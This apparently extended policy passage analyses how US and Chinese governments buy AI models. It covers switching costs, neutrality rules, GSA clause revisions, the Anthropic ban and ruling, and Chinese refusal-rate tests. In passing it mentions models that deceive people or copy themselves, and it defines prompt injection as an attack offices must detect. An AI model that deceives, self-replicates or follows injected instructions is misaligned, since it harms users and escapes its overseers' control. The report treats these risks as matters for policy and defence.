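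The vendor could use the same protection to raise its price instead. If the models were equally good, it could charge up to $2.35 million a year before the agency had a reason to leave. It can't do both fully, because each extra dollar it charges reduces how badly it can behave before the agency has a reason to leave.

The public may be worse off than this calculation suggests, because *b* includes only the costs that the agency notices and counts. If the model gives a claimant a wrong answer about a benefit and the claimant gives up, the agency may never know. The result also depends on the planning period. Over four years the price saving alone would be $1.6 million, enough to justify the move, but an official who has to find $1.5 million in this year's budget may not be able to wait that long to recover it.

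Other customers give locked-in agencies some protection. If a developer sells the same model to everyone, a serious decline in its behavior would also drive away businesses and private subscribers, who can leave more easily. This protection is weaker against faults that appear mainly in government work, such as errors about benefit rules, because few other customers would notice them.

### Keeping the exit cheap

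An agency can reduce *S*. If it cut the cost of switching in the example from $1.5 million to $0.5 million, the $0.8 million saving would justify leaving, and the vendor would have to lower its price or improve its model to keep the contract.

Using several vendors through one platform is probably the most effective way to avoid lock-in, because employees can change models without learning a new product. USAi does this for federal agencies and also includes tools for evaluating models. It used to be free, but Will's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (2026) reports that GSA now charges a platform fee plus the cost of usage. An agency can still get Gemini or Grok alone for less than 50 cents, so for now it may pay more for access to several vendors than for one.

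Portability terms require a vendor to return data, and sometimes custom settings, in a form that others can use. Contracts can also make the vendor pay part of the cost of leaving. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the March 2026 draft of GSA's AI clause barred vendors from using government data to train or improve models for other customers, which would stop an incumbent from turning one agency's data into an advantage over rivals elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists two changes GSA proposed in June: a cap on the contractor's liability for the cost of taking a system out of service, and a requirement that GSA give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause. These changes made the terms fairer to contractors, but they would also have left agencies with more of the cost of leaving and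 made it slower to leave a vendor that had broken its obligations.

A good portability term may let an agency export its files quickly, but thousands of its employees may still know only one product. Short contracts give the agency more chances to leave but don't lower the cost of switching. The new pay-per-use agreements may help more, since an agency with no minimum commitment can test another model by moving a little work to it at a time.

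### Do agencies actually switch?

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is keeping Claude for now but has begun to replace it. HHS gave Claude to its workforce in December 2025. *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026) reports that in October 2026, with the $1 offer about to end, the department announced plans to give Anthropic a temporary contract without competition. HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summarizing, data analysis, access to applications and administrative controls. Other leading chatbots do most of these things. The department reasoned that Claude is Anthropic's proprietary model and that it needed to continue its existing deployment. An agency could give the same reasons for keeping almost any commercial model it already uses.

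Tillipman told Alder that the notice looked like an admission of dependence, and that the difficulty of switching does not normally justify avoiding competition. If switching was too expensive, she said, HHS had negotiated badly despite many warnings. Read more charitably, the award is supposed to be limited, and a gap in service could disrupt work across a large department. But a department that needs a special contract to avoid an interruption is not in a strong position to complain about the model's behavior.

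The Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, began moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini earlier in 2026. Elsa is the agency's own tool built on a commercial model, the arrangement that should make the model easiest to replace. The agency started the move after the Trump administration banned Anthropic's products across the government in a dispute with the Pentagon. The case shows that an agency can start to change models when ordered to, but not that the change was cheap or that Claude had behaved badly.

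Anthropic says that civilian agencies' use of Claude grew about 20-fold in the year to October 2026, which suggests that the ban did not keep them away for long. The growth does not measure how many agencies left another model, because a new user of Claude may also keep using ChatGPT.

The VA's decision to drop its tool for detecting suicidal thinking is a clearer case of an agency leaving a product, but the tool was not yet in production and few people were used to it. HHS now plans a competition that would award contracts to several AI developers at once. Its employees could then switch models without another special award, and the department could give a model more or less work based on its record on accuracy.

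## What do the US rules on politically neutral AI require?

Every developer that bids in HHS's competition will have to supply documents meant to show that its model is truthful and politically neutral. Federal agencies have had to ask for such documents since December 2025. The requirement comes from Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025.

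### The two principles

The order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". OMB implemented it through memorandum M-26-04, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

"Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily find out about them.

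Under that exception, an employee may still ask for a speech in favor of one party's tax plan, and a developer may presumably give its model an editorial position if it tells users. The rules mainly target judgments that developers build in on purpose and users can't see. It is less clear whether the rules cover a slant that a model picked up by accident from its training text. No developer encoded it intentionally, but an agency could still argue that the model manipulates its responses.

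Truth-seeking overlaps heavily with honesty, which is a safety property. Whichever party is in power, a benefits office is better off with a model that flags conflicting records than one that produces a made-up answer. Neutrality is more contentious, partly because the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma. OMB left the example out when it restated the principle.

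### What vendors must supply

M-26-04 applies to any language model an agency buys, however the agency plans to use it. Every solicitation must ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes the training, the known risks and the model's scores on standard tests
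- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, for which a general email inbox is enough.

Large developers usually already publish use policies, cards and guides for all their customers, so meeting this minimum takes them little extra work. It matters more for a developer like xAI, which released Grok 4 without a card.

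An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it, and OMB suggests this might apply to models that serve the public. The agency can request the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. It can ask which kinds of output the developer's filters restrict, whether any training took place abroad, and whether the developer changed the model to satisfy a foreign government. It can also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, and for scores on honesty and accuracy on ambiguous questions. A reseller or integrator may have to disclose its own changes to the model.

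A careful buyer could learn a lot from this information if the developer cooperates. Vought concedes that when an agency buys through a reseller or integrator, the information available depends on what the developer is willing to provide. He also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights.

A footnote allows agencies to use the documents more broadly when they compare bids, if the solicitation includes relevant evaluation factors. An agency could therefore award points for a model's honesty scores, but OMB does not require it to.

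### Documents instead of a test

An agency must collect enough information to decide whether a model complies with the principles, but M-26-04 does not specify how to decide. OMB sets no test that every model must take and no passing score. Two agencies could therefore follow the memorandum and still reach opposite conclusions from the same model card.

OMB had some reason not to set a single pass mark for political balance. It notes that neutrality will probably matter less than truth-seeking in a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, and a pass mark would make little sense there. But OMB also sets no pass mark for chatbots that agencies offer to voters.

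Hickok supports the aim of nonpartisan government AI but argues that the documents will be only as good as the detail in them. OMB doesn't specify how much detail a card must contain, so a vendor can comply with generic answers. OMB also lets vendors rely on their own test scores, and users' complaints may go only to the vendor, which decides whether to fix anything. Hickok also argues that a language model has no mechanism for determining what is factual. That objection to the rule seems too strong, because a buyer can still measure how often a model's factual answers are right and how often its answers indicate uncertainty.

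Agencies are supposed to label the transparency requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment, meaning important enough to affect whether the government would sign or pay at all. The label helps an agency defend a decision to terminate the contract for default. Under M-26-04, though, termination is for cases in which the agency has identified a violation and the vendor refuses to correct it, so one slanted answer would not be enough on its own.

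The principles are nominally a pass/fail condition, but a vendor can largely meet them by supplying the right documents, as with the GovAI Coalition's fact sheet.

### Deadlines, exemptions and expiry

The requirements apply to every solicitation or order for a language model issued after December 11, 2025. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report violations. Agencies must add the terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and no later than before they use an option to extend.

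Hickok calls this "a massive loophole", since most of the main developers already had government contracts. xAI's agreement for Grok, for example, runs until March 2027. The loophole is probably smaller than it looks, because the rules cover new orders even when an agency places them under an older agreement. Agencies that bought a year of ChatGPT in 2025 would have had to place a new order to keep it.

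The rules exempt national security systems and AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administrative work, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to national security systems too. An agency that downloads a model under a free, open-source license need not apply the requirements, but should check the model against the principles before using it. OMB expects similar documentation for models an agency builds itself. Agencies should follow the guidance where practicable for tools that generate images or voices.

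M-26-04 expires in December 2027, two years after its issue, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Developers therefore have little reason to make expensive changes to their training to meet OMB's guidance, though the executive order has no expiry date.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

OMB left agencies to write the contract terms. GSA's wording matters most because many agencies buy through its contracts. That wording changed twice in about seven months.

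| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | In force since October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts to ensure" that the system follows both principles | "Ensure" that the model follows both principles | "Reasonable efforts" at factual accuracy |
| Neutrality | No manipulation in favor of dogmas "such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | No manipulation in favor of "ideological dogma" | No explicit duty, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
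| Contractor's liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Reasonable costs, with a cap set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered AI systems in general as well as language models. It barred contractors from intentionally encoding partisan judgments but omitted the order's exception for judgments that users request or can readily see. On a literal reading, a contractor would have been in breach even if it had disclosed the judgment to everyone. The draft also made contractors liable for the cost of taking a system out of service, but only if an agency ended the contract for violating the principles, not for other breaches such as mishandling government data.

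Four civil liberties groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Protect Democracy Project and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (2026), objected to the draft in April. They pointed out that it relied on broad concepts such as objectivity without explaining what they would mean in practice, and argued that nobody can technically define or measure ideological neutrality. Their most important objection was that the draft contradicted itself by demanding neutrality while naming one viewpoint as disfavored.

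GSA dropped the reference to DEI in June but made the duty stricter. According to Jenner & Block, contractors could no longer excuse a violation by pointing to their AI provider's commercial practices, because GSA had removed the phrase "commercial efforts". The new draft also made the ban harder to evade by listing the ways ideological content might enter a model, including the choice of training data, later fine-tuning, system prompts and the documents a system looks up before it answers.

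Besides giving contractors the cost cap and the chance to fix violations, the June draft would, according to Crowell & Moring, require the government to disclose enough for them to understand why it had found a violation.

### Why GSA retreated

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Many came from companies that sell or host models they did not train. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, wrote that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its own platform, asked GSA to withdraw the whole rule. Some companies warned that they might have to sell to the government outside GSA's contracts.

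The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, made the most detailed case. It argued that engineers cannot turn words like "neutral" and "nonpartisan" into technical measures that work every time, because users can always find ways to draw out a slanted answer. It also saw a contradiction in the draft, which required contractors to detect and reduce bias while its neutrality principle seemed to forbid them from filtering the model's answers. A developer that adjusts a model to remove one slant may have to make a judgment that somebody else considers ideological.

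The association also objected to the proposed tests. GSA planned to use its own benchmarks and reveal them only if it took action against a contractor, so vendors would not know the tests in advance. The association asked for a duty of "commercially reasonable efforts", widely accepted public tests and no liability for decommissioning costs. It also objected to exposure under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly make false claims for government money and could apply to a vendor that falsely promises neutrality.

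Civil liberties groups objected to the same provisions mainly because of how officials might use them. EPIC (2026), writing with CDT, EFF and the nonprofit Upturn, warned that undefined requirements and government-made benchmarks would give officials wide discretion over which models complied. Developers might then change their models to suit a particular administration. The same discretion underlies the vendors' complaints, because an undefined duty is risky for a vendor when an official can decide later what it means.

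By October, the neutrality duty was mostly gone, leaving the duty to make "reasonable efforts" at factual accuracy. The wording that Will quotes lists the priorities as "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", without the earlier "historical" before "accuracy". The ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" is also gone.

GSA says it revised the clause in response to stakeholder feedback, to clarify obligations and make it more workable commercially. It does not expect to publish a line-by-line account of the changes, so outsiders can't be sure which comments persuaded it, but the phrase "reasonable efforts" is close to what the software vendors requested. Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had warned about the $1 offers, greeted the changes with "Hallelujah," according to *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will,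 2026). She thought they showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually", but noted that GSA could go only so far while the executive order stands.

The revised clause keeps parts of the old draft. A contractor must still supply, on request, documentation and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles", even though the clause no longer lists them. The government may also assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what that phrase means. She worries that officials could use it to label some content ideological and refuse to work with the vendor.

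The government's right to suspend a model at any time is broader than in the June draft, which allowed suspension only until the vendor had satisfactorily addressed performance problems. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thinks an official could still use the clause "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor", but considers the final version a better balance with "less opportunity for political weaponization".

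OMB's M-26-04 still requires contract terms that address compliance with the principles, but GSA's clause now barely addresses neutrality, so an agency that buys through GSA may need to add its own term. The clause could also change again, because GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its normal regulations that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that the formal process is still to come.

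### How agencies have applied the rules

The Department of Energy wrote a stricter clause than GSA's. It appears in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to the department's contracting officers that takes its title from OMB's memorandum. The department issued the letter on May 8, about two months after OMB's deadline for new policies.

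Under the Department of Energy's clause, a model's default answers must not consistently lean towards or against any party, ideology or point of view, though users may still ask for a particular perspective. The clause is clearer than GSA's wording because it describes a pattern across many answers and applies equally to every side. The contractor must test for ideological and demographic bias, verify at least once a year that the system still complies (unless the government sets another schedule), and fix systematic bias at its own expense.

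If a contractor materially fails to comply, the department can give it a deadline to correct the problem. After that, the department may withhold payment, suspend some of the system's functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation or use its other contract rights, including termination. A bad evaluation could hurt the contractor when it competes for later contracts.

In the letter, a civilian department also tells its buyers how to choose a winner. Solicitations should include minimum accuracy and performance thresholds, which are pass/fail, and scored criteria on responsible AI and the ability to reduce risks. These qualities are close to safety properties, but the letter doesn't suggest a threshold or a number of points, so a contracting officer could still give them very little weight.

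The department also doesn't settle who will write the bias tests. The clause refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which doesn't make clear whether the contractor or the government writes them. The letter applies only where AI is a predominant function of the purchase. It also excludes the management and operating contracts under which outside organizations run most of the national laboratories, so some of the department's most sophisticated users of AI are outside the policy for now. The department says research raises complications and promises further guidance.

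The rules have changed contract terms, but no agency appears to have announced that it refused, amended or ended a contract because a model violated the principles. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful or inaccurate model were "pretty harsh". Hickok wrote in March 2026 that the administration had not yet imposed any penalties. The government's ban on Claude that year came from a separate dispute over military uses.

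Grok looks like the obvious test of these rules. A coalition that included Hickok's organization told OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing answers about a "white genocide" in South Africa and answers that repeated Holocaust deniers' talking points. Such answers seem to fail both principles, but agencies kept expanding their use of the model. The version they use may behave differently from the public one, and Hickok acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what vendors supply to the government. Even so, if the administration wanted to show that the rules applied to every vendor, it could have published the results of a review.

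Agencies may have resolved some problems privately, and OMB's procedure encourages this by giving vendors a chance to correct violations. But a developer deciding how much to spend on compliance can see only the public record, which so far gives it little reason to fear losing a sale.

### Can anyone measure neutrality?

Supporters of the rules have a good argument for some kind of neutrality. A citizen who dislikes the politics of a government chatbot can't switch to another, as a private customer could. Government employees may also use the same model to draft thousands of letters and summaries, so a slight slant could spread widely before anyone noticed it. A hidden partisan instruction would be wrong in a public tool even if most of its users agreed with it.

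Some kinds of slant are also measurable. M-26-04 mentions tests with pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might write 200 pairs of requests that differ only in the party, such as asking for a speech supporting each party's tax plan. If the model refuses four requests for one party and 30 for the other, it is treating them differently. The tester can compare the length, tone and number of caveats in the answers in the same way. The civil liberties groups' claim that neutrality is not measurable is therefore too broad, at least for this kind of unequal treatment.

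Prompt pairs work less well for factual questions. Suppose one party's candidate claims that unemployment rose last year and the other's claims that it fell. If the official figures show that it fell, a truthful model has to agree with the second candidate. It would then lose points on a test that rewards equal treatment, but not on one that rewards accuracy. The two principles can therefore conflict, and someone has to decide which questions have a settled answer.

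If the government decides what counts as ideological, it may be judging answers about its own record. An administration that dislikes an accurate answer about its policies could call it ideological. This is a reasonable objection to the rule even without evidence that it has happened, because a vendor that depends on government sales may soften such answers in advance.

Public tests would limit this discretion, as the software vendors argue, but they would also let developers tune their models to the questions. For that reason, OMB's general purchasing rules direct agencies to keep test data from vendors. An agency could publish its method, scoring rules and a sample of the questions, keep the other questions secret until the test is over, and then let outsiders check whether it treated both parties alike.

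## Can a vendor keep its own usage limits and still sell to civilian agencies?

OMB requires vendors to supply an acceptable use policy, in which the developer lists what customers may not do with its model. In March 2026, about three months after that requirement took effect, GSA proposed a contract clause that would have overridden these policies. President Trump had just ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to give up two of its usage limits.

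### What a usage policy does

A usage policy restricts the customer. Anthropic's terms, for example, bar customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to build autonomous weapons, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (2026). Such a policy is not a safety property of the model, but developers enforce it partly by training the model to decline some requests. They also add filters that block others, and may suspend a customer who keeps trying.

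Limits like these don't affect most civilian office work, but some agencies could make requests that a developer's rules restrict. A public health office might ask about lethal doses of a poison, a police laboratory might ask how a drug is made, and an immigration agency might want to track large numbers of people.

A buyer can object that legislators and courts already decide what an agency may do, and that a private company shouldn't add its own prohibitions. A developer can also change its policy during a contract, and the agency may find out only when the model stops doing a task. Developers can reply that some uses are lawful only because no legislator foresaw them, and that they know their models' weaknesses better than the buyer does.

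The buyer's objection seems strongest when a policy blocks work that the agency is legally required to do, as it might for the public health office. It is weaker when the developer thinks its model is too unreliable for the job, since a model can do a lawful task badly.

### The terms GSA proposed in March

GSA's March draft would have let agencies use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" until the contract ended, and the contractor could not have withdrawn this permission. A developer therefore could not have cut off an agency for a lawful use that the developer's own policy forbade. The clause would also have overridden any conflicting policy or commercial agreement of the contractor or the model's developer.

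The draft also barred the system from refusing to produce an answer or analysis because of either company's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights.

Suppose an agency lawfully asked a model to compile profiles of everyone at a public meeting. The vendor would have had to remove any filter that blocked the request for that agency, but if the model declined because of its training, the vendor could have pointed to the exemption for retraining. A developer that trained its limits into the model would therefore probably have kept more of them than one that relied on filters. But GSA didn't define "discretionary policies", so an agency might have argued that the trained refusal was a breach too.

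Another term required contractors to follow "eyes off" procedures, under which their staff could read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. This is a sensible privacy rule, but a developer would have struggled to tell whether an agency was following the developer's usage policy.

The draft let an agency and a contractor agree to change the license and the refusal rule for a particular order, but not the rule that the clause prevailed over other terms. It already included the duty to report weakened guardrails, so GSA apparently wanted guardrails as long as they did not stop the government from doing something lawful.

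Companies that resell or build on someone else's model would have been in the hardest position. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the VA. The company would have had to answer for its AI provider's compliance with the whole clause, even though it had a standard online contract with that provider that it could not negotiate. If the model refused a request, the company would have been in breach with no way to fix the problem.

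Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses the draft in the context of the Anthropic dispute, in which the Pentagon had demanded to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". GSA was proposing nearly the same condition for civilian agencies.

### What is left of those terms

Jenner & Block reported that GSA dropped the broad license and the bar on refusals in its June draft. The new license covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and only the model's commercially available features. The law firm Venable (2026) called this much improved, but thought that giving government contractors an automatic right to use the model could cause problems. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, also welcomed the narrower license.

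Will's account of the changes between June and October includes none to the license, so the narrower version presumably still applies. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the version now in force still overrides any conflicting contractor policy or terms of service, including terms a user accepts by clicking a button.

A vendor can keep its usage policy as long as the policy doesn't conflict with the clause. If an immigration agency buys a model to summarize case files, the developer's ban on mass surveillance doesn't affect that use. If the contract names large-scale tracking as the purpose, the license would cover that use and would probably override the ban. A developer would have to object before the contract is signed, but it may not be part of the negotiations if the agency buys through a reseller.

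### The order to stop using Claude

The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons with terms that allowed all lawful uses of Claude, and Anthropic refused. After Anthropic made the disagreement public, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security.

Trump's order went much further than the Pentagon. In a social media post in late February 2026, the president told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. MeriTalk lists eight agencies besides the Pentagon that issued final orders to do so:

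- the Treasury, State, Energy and Homeland Security departments
- the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment
- the Nuclear Regulatory Commission
- the Federal Housing Finance Agency
- GSA itself.

GSA's removal of Claude mattered most to other civilian buyers because many of them order through GSA. The removal could affect an agency that had no complaint about Claude's work. A housing regulator, for instance, has no obvious stake in a dispute about autonomous weapons.

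The Food and Drug Administration chose Gemini to replace Claude in its Elsa chatbot. The new license may have cost little at Google's introductory price, and testing and retraining probably cost more. Neither MeriTalk nor FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports what any civilian agency spent.

Compliance was uneven even within a single department, since HHS, which includes the Food and Drug Administration, was still using Claude in October.

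Anthropic sued, and on March 26 Rita Lin, a federal district judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures. She delayed her order by seven days (Lin 2026), so the ban was in force for about five weeks. An agency that had begun to switch vendors in that time could continue, and may have had little reason to switch back while the case was undecided.

### What the court decided

Lin made the block permanent on August 27, 2026. She ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and had denied it the notice and chance to respond that due process requires. She also ruled that Hegseth had not followed the established procedure when he made the designation.

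The government had argued that it could not trust Anthropic, citing in part the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its models. She noted that days before Hegseth called the company a risk, he had proposed using emergency powers to compel it to supply its technology. The government was also still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, one of the company's newer models.

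Anthropic lost part of the case. Lin rejected its claim that the government had violated the separation of powers. She also ruled for the government on the claims about five agencies, including HHS, the VA and NASA, because the record did not show that those agencies had taken final action.

Lin's ruling separates a customer's right to reject a vendor's terms from a government's power to punish a critic. She wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice." Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that she had made the same point in March, saying the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command.

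By the same reasoning, the Department of Energy could decide it needs a model without a particular usage limit, make that a pass/fail condition in its solicitation, and turn away every vendor that keeps the limit. It could not join a government-wide boycott meant to punish a vendor for criticizing the administration. The ruling protects a vendor's right to argue for its limits in public, but it doesn't oblige any agency to accept those limits.

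Lin refused the government's request for a seven-day pause, and the Justice Department did not immediately say whether it would appeal. A separate case about the Pentagon's restrictions was pending in Washington, DC, where an appeals court had declined to suspend them during the litigation. Wilkinson described Anthropic's legal battle with the Pentagon as ongoing in late October, so the company's position is not yet secure.

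GSA was offering Claude again by August, before the October agreement on usage-based pricing. According to GSA's November list, state, local, territorial and tribal governments can also use the new offer, while Gemini and Grok are available only to federal agencies. Wilkinson's report on the agreement mentions no change to Anthropic's usage policy.

### Did Anthropic's limits cost it civilian sales?

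A developer could conclude from this episode that safety limits are bad for business. Anthropic refused one customer's terms and was then shut out of agencies that had no part in the dispute. It had to sue to get back in, which a small company might not have been able to afford. Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action, according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

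But the outcome on the civilian side looks much less frightening. The ban lasted only about five weeks, and Anthropic says civilian use of Claude still grew over the year. GSA dropped proposed terms that would have overridden Anthropic's usage policy, then signed an agreement lasting more than two years. Other technology companies also had an interest in this result. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and FedScoop describes the industry as overwhelmingly on the company's side.

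The second reading seems more accurate for civilian sales so far, though the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. GSA narrowed its license in June, more than two months before the final ruling, and contractors had practical reasons for wanting the change that had little to do with safety. A reseller doesn't want to promise that a model it can't control will never refuse a request. Claude's return also doesn't show that agencies value Anthropic's limits. Some may just like the product, and others, like HHS, may have found it too hard to stop using.

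The ruling also depended heavily on officials' public statements. Lin relied on their "contemporaneous words and deeds" to find that they wanted to make an example of Anthropic. A more careful administration could let a contract expire, or use the GSA clause to suspend a model, without mentioning the vendor's opinions. The developer would then find it much harder to prove retaliation, and might never learn why it lost the sale.

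No major developer appears to have announced looser usage terms for civilian agencies, and OpenAI's deal was with the Pentagon. If developers had concluded that usage limits were losing them civilian business, some might have made such a change. But vendors can negotiate exceptions in individual orders without publicity, so their published policies may not show everything they have conceded.

The two disputed limits also rarely matter to a civilian agency. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons does not affect an employee who uses Claude to summarize public comments. But a limit that blocked everyday agency work, such as screening benefit claims for fraud, would give the agency an ordinary business reason to choose another vendor, and Lin's ruling would not prevent that.

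## What must a model do to be bought by Chinese government offices?

China's political requirements apply when a developer offers a model to the public, and government offices are then supposed to buy only models that have met them. The US rules on political neutrality apply later, when a vendor sells a language model to the government.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* with the state planning agency in October 2025. Under the guidelines, for general uses such as answering questions and drafting documents, government offices should adopt only "market-tested" products whose developers have filed them with the internet regulator. For specialized work, such as law enforcement or predicting market risks, offices may have models trained on their own data.

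The guidelines don't recommend any model or explain how to choose between two that qualify. The regulator calls them a "basic reference", and they set no penalty for an office that buys an unfiled model.

Regulators designed the filing requirement for services offered to the public, especially those that can influence public opinion. It would not obviously apply to an assistant that only officials use, so the guidelines extend the public standard to internal office work.

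Filing probably rules out few Chinese vendors. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）*, a report from the China Internet Network Information Center, counted 538 filed services by the end of August 2025, plus 263 that had completed a separate registration.

### The assessment behind filing

Before filing, a developer assesses its own service or hires another company to do so, and then submits a report. The assessment method comes from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025 and kept the earlier document's main pass marks.

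The "T" means the standard is recommended, so companies can choose whether to follow it, as Geopolitechs explained in *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (2024) when the draft came out. But one of its stated purposes is to support filing, so a developer that wants to file has little reason to ignore it. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud businesses helped draft the standard.

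Both documents list the same 31 risks, in five groups:

- content that violates "socialist core values" (8 risks), such as inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading false and harmful information
- discrimination (9), for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or health
- commercial violations (5), such as infringing intellectual property
- violations of other people's rights (7), such as revealing personal information or endangering someone's health
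- inaccurate or unhelpful content (2) in services that need greater safety, such as medical information.

Many of these are ordinary safety properties. A private customer would also want a model that refuses to promote terrorism and keeps personal information private, but would have no obvious reason to care whether an answer harms the national image. The standard doesn't define harm to the national image. Developers have to write their own procedures for recognizing each risk, and a cautious developer will presumably interpret the political risks broadly.

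TC260 also told developers in 2024 to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons. None of these dangers has its own entry among the 31 risks, and the document contains no test for them.

### Three tests and their pass marks

For the first test, the developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, asks the model at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and checks its answers. At least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk, both when people check them and when software does.

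This pass mark applies to the model's own output, before any filtering, so a developer has to train the model to give acceptable answers. Anyone who later downloads the model also gets the effects of that training, which is one reason researchers have looked for censorship in Chinese models used abroad.

The other two tests measure refusals. The developer draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The developer also draws at least 300 questions from a separate bank of questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these. This second bank must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A model that avoids politics altogether would fail, so the developer has to teach it an acceptable way to discuss such subjects.

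Here is how a hypothetical model might do:

| Test | Questions | Needed to pass | Model's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of listed risks | 1,000 | At least 900 | 930 | Pass |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 285 | 288 | Pass |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | At most 15 | 18 | Fail |

The model fails because it refuses three harmless questions too many. Suppose the developer retrains it to refuse less often. It now refuses 13 of the harmless questions but only 284 of the harmful ones, so it fails the second test by one question. To pass both tests, it has to get better at telling harmful questions from harmless ones. That would also help ordinary users, at least on subjects where they agree with the regulator about what is harmful.

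The tests are much weaker on honesty. The question bank must have at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups but only 20 for each of the others. That means at least 400 questions on the eight risks under "socialist core values" but as few as 40 on the two risks about inaccurate or unhelpful answers. If a bank of 2,000 has only 40 of these, a random draw of 1,000 will include about 20. A model could get all 20 wrong and still score 98% if its other answers all passed.

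The Standardization Administration of China also requires developers to reduce errors in general, but it sets no pass mark for accuracy. An assessor checks only that the developer has technical measures to improve accuracy. False information is listed among the "core values" risks, so some questions about those risks may expose invented facts.

The Chinese approach is more exact than OMB's reliance on vendors' documents. But developers can write their own test questions, so they can easily train a model to pass. TC260's 2024 document also lets a developer report that it has only "partially met" the requirements, if it explains what it will do about the rest. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the document, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

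### What else offices are supposed to do

Filing covers a product in general, while the guidelines add duties for the office that uses it, several of which concern safety. Offices must review content in public-facing services. Depending on the use, they can have staff check the answers, screen them automatically or compare the output of several models. The stated aims are to prevent made-up answers, keep the model within its task and protect the government's credibility. Offices must also warn users about the model's limits and treat it as an aid to staff.

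Before launching a model, an office must test its algorithms, output, functions and connected data, and fix any problems. Once the model is in use, the office must detect attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a request or document to take control of the model. It must also monitor accuracy and collect user feedback. The Cyberspace Administration of China sets no thresholds for these requirements, so an office could test a model carelessly and still claim to have complied.

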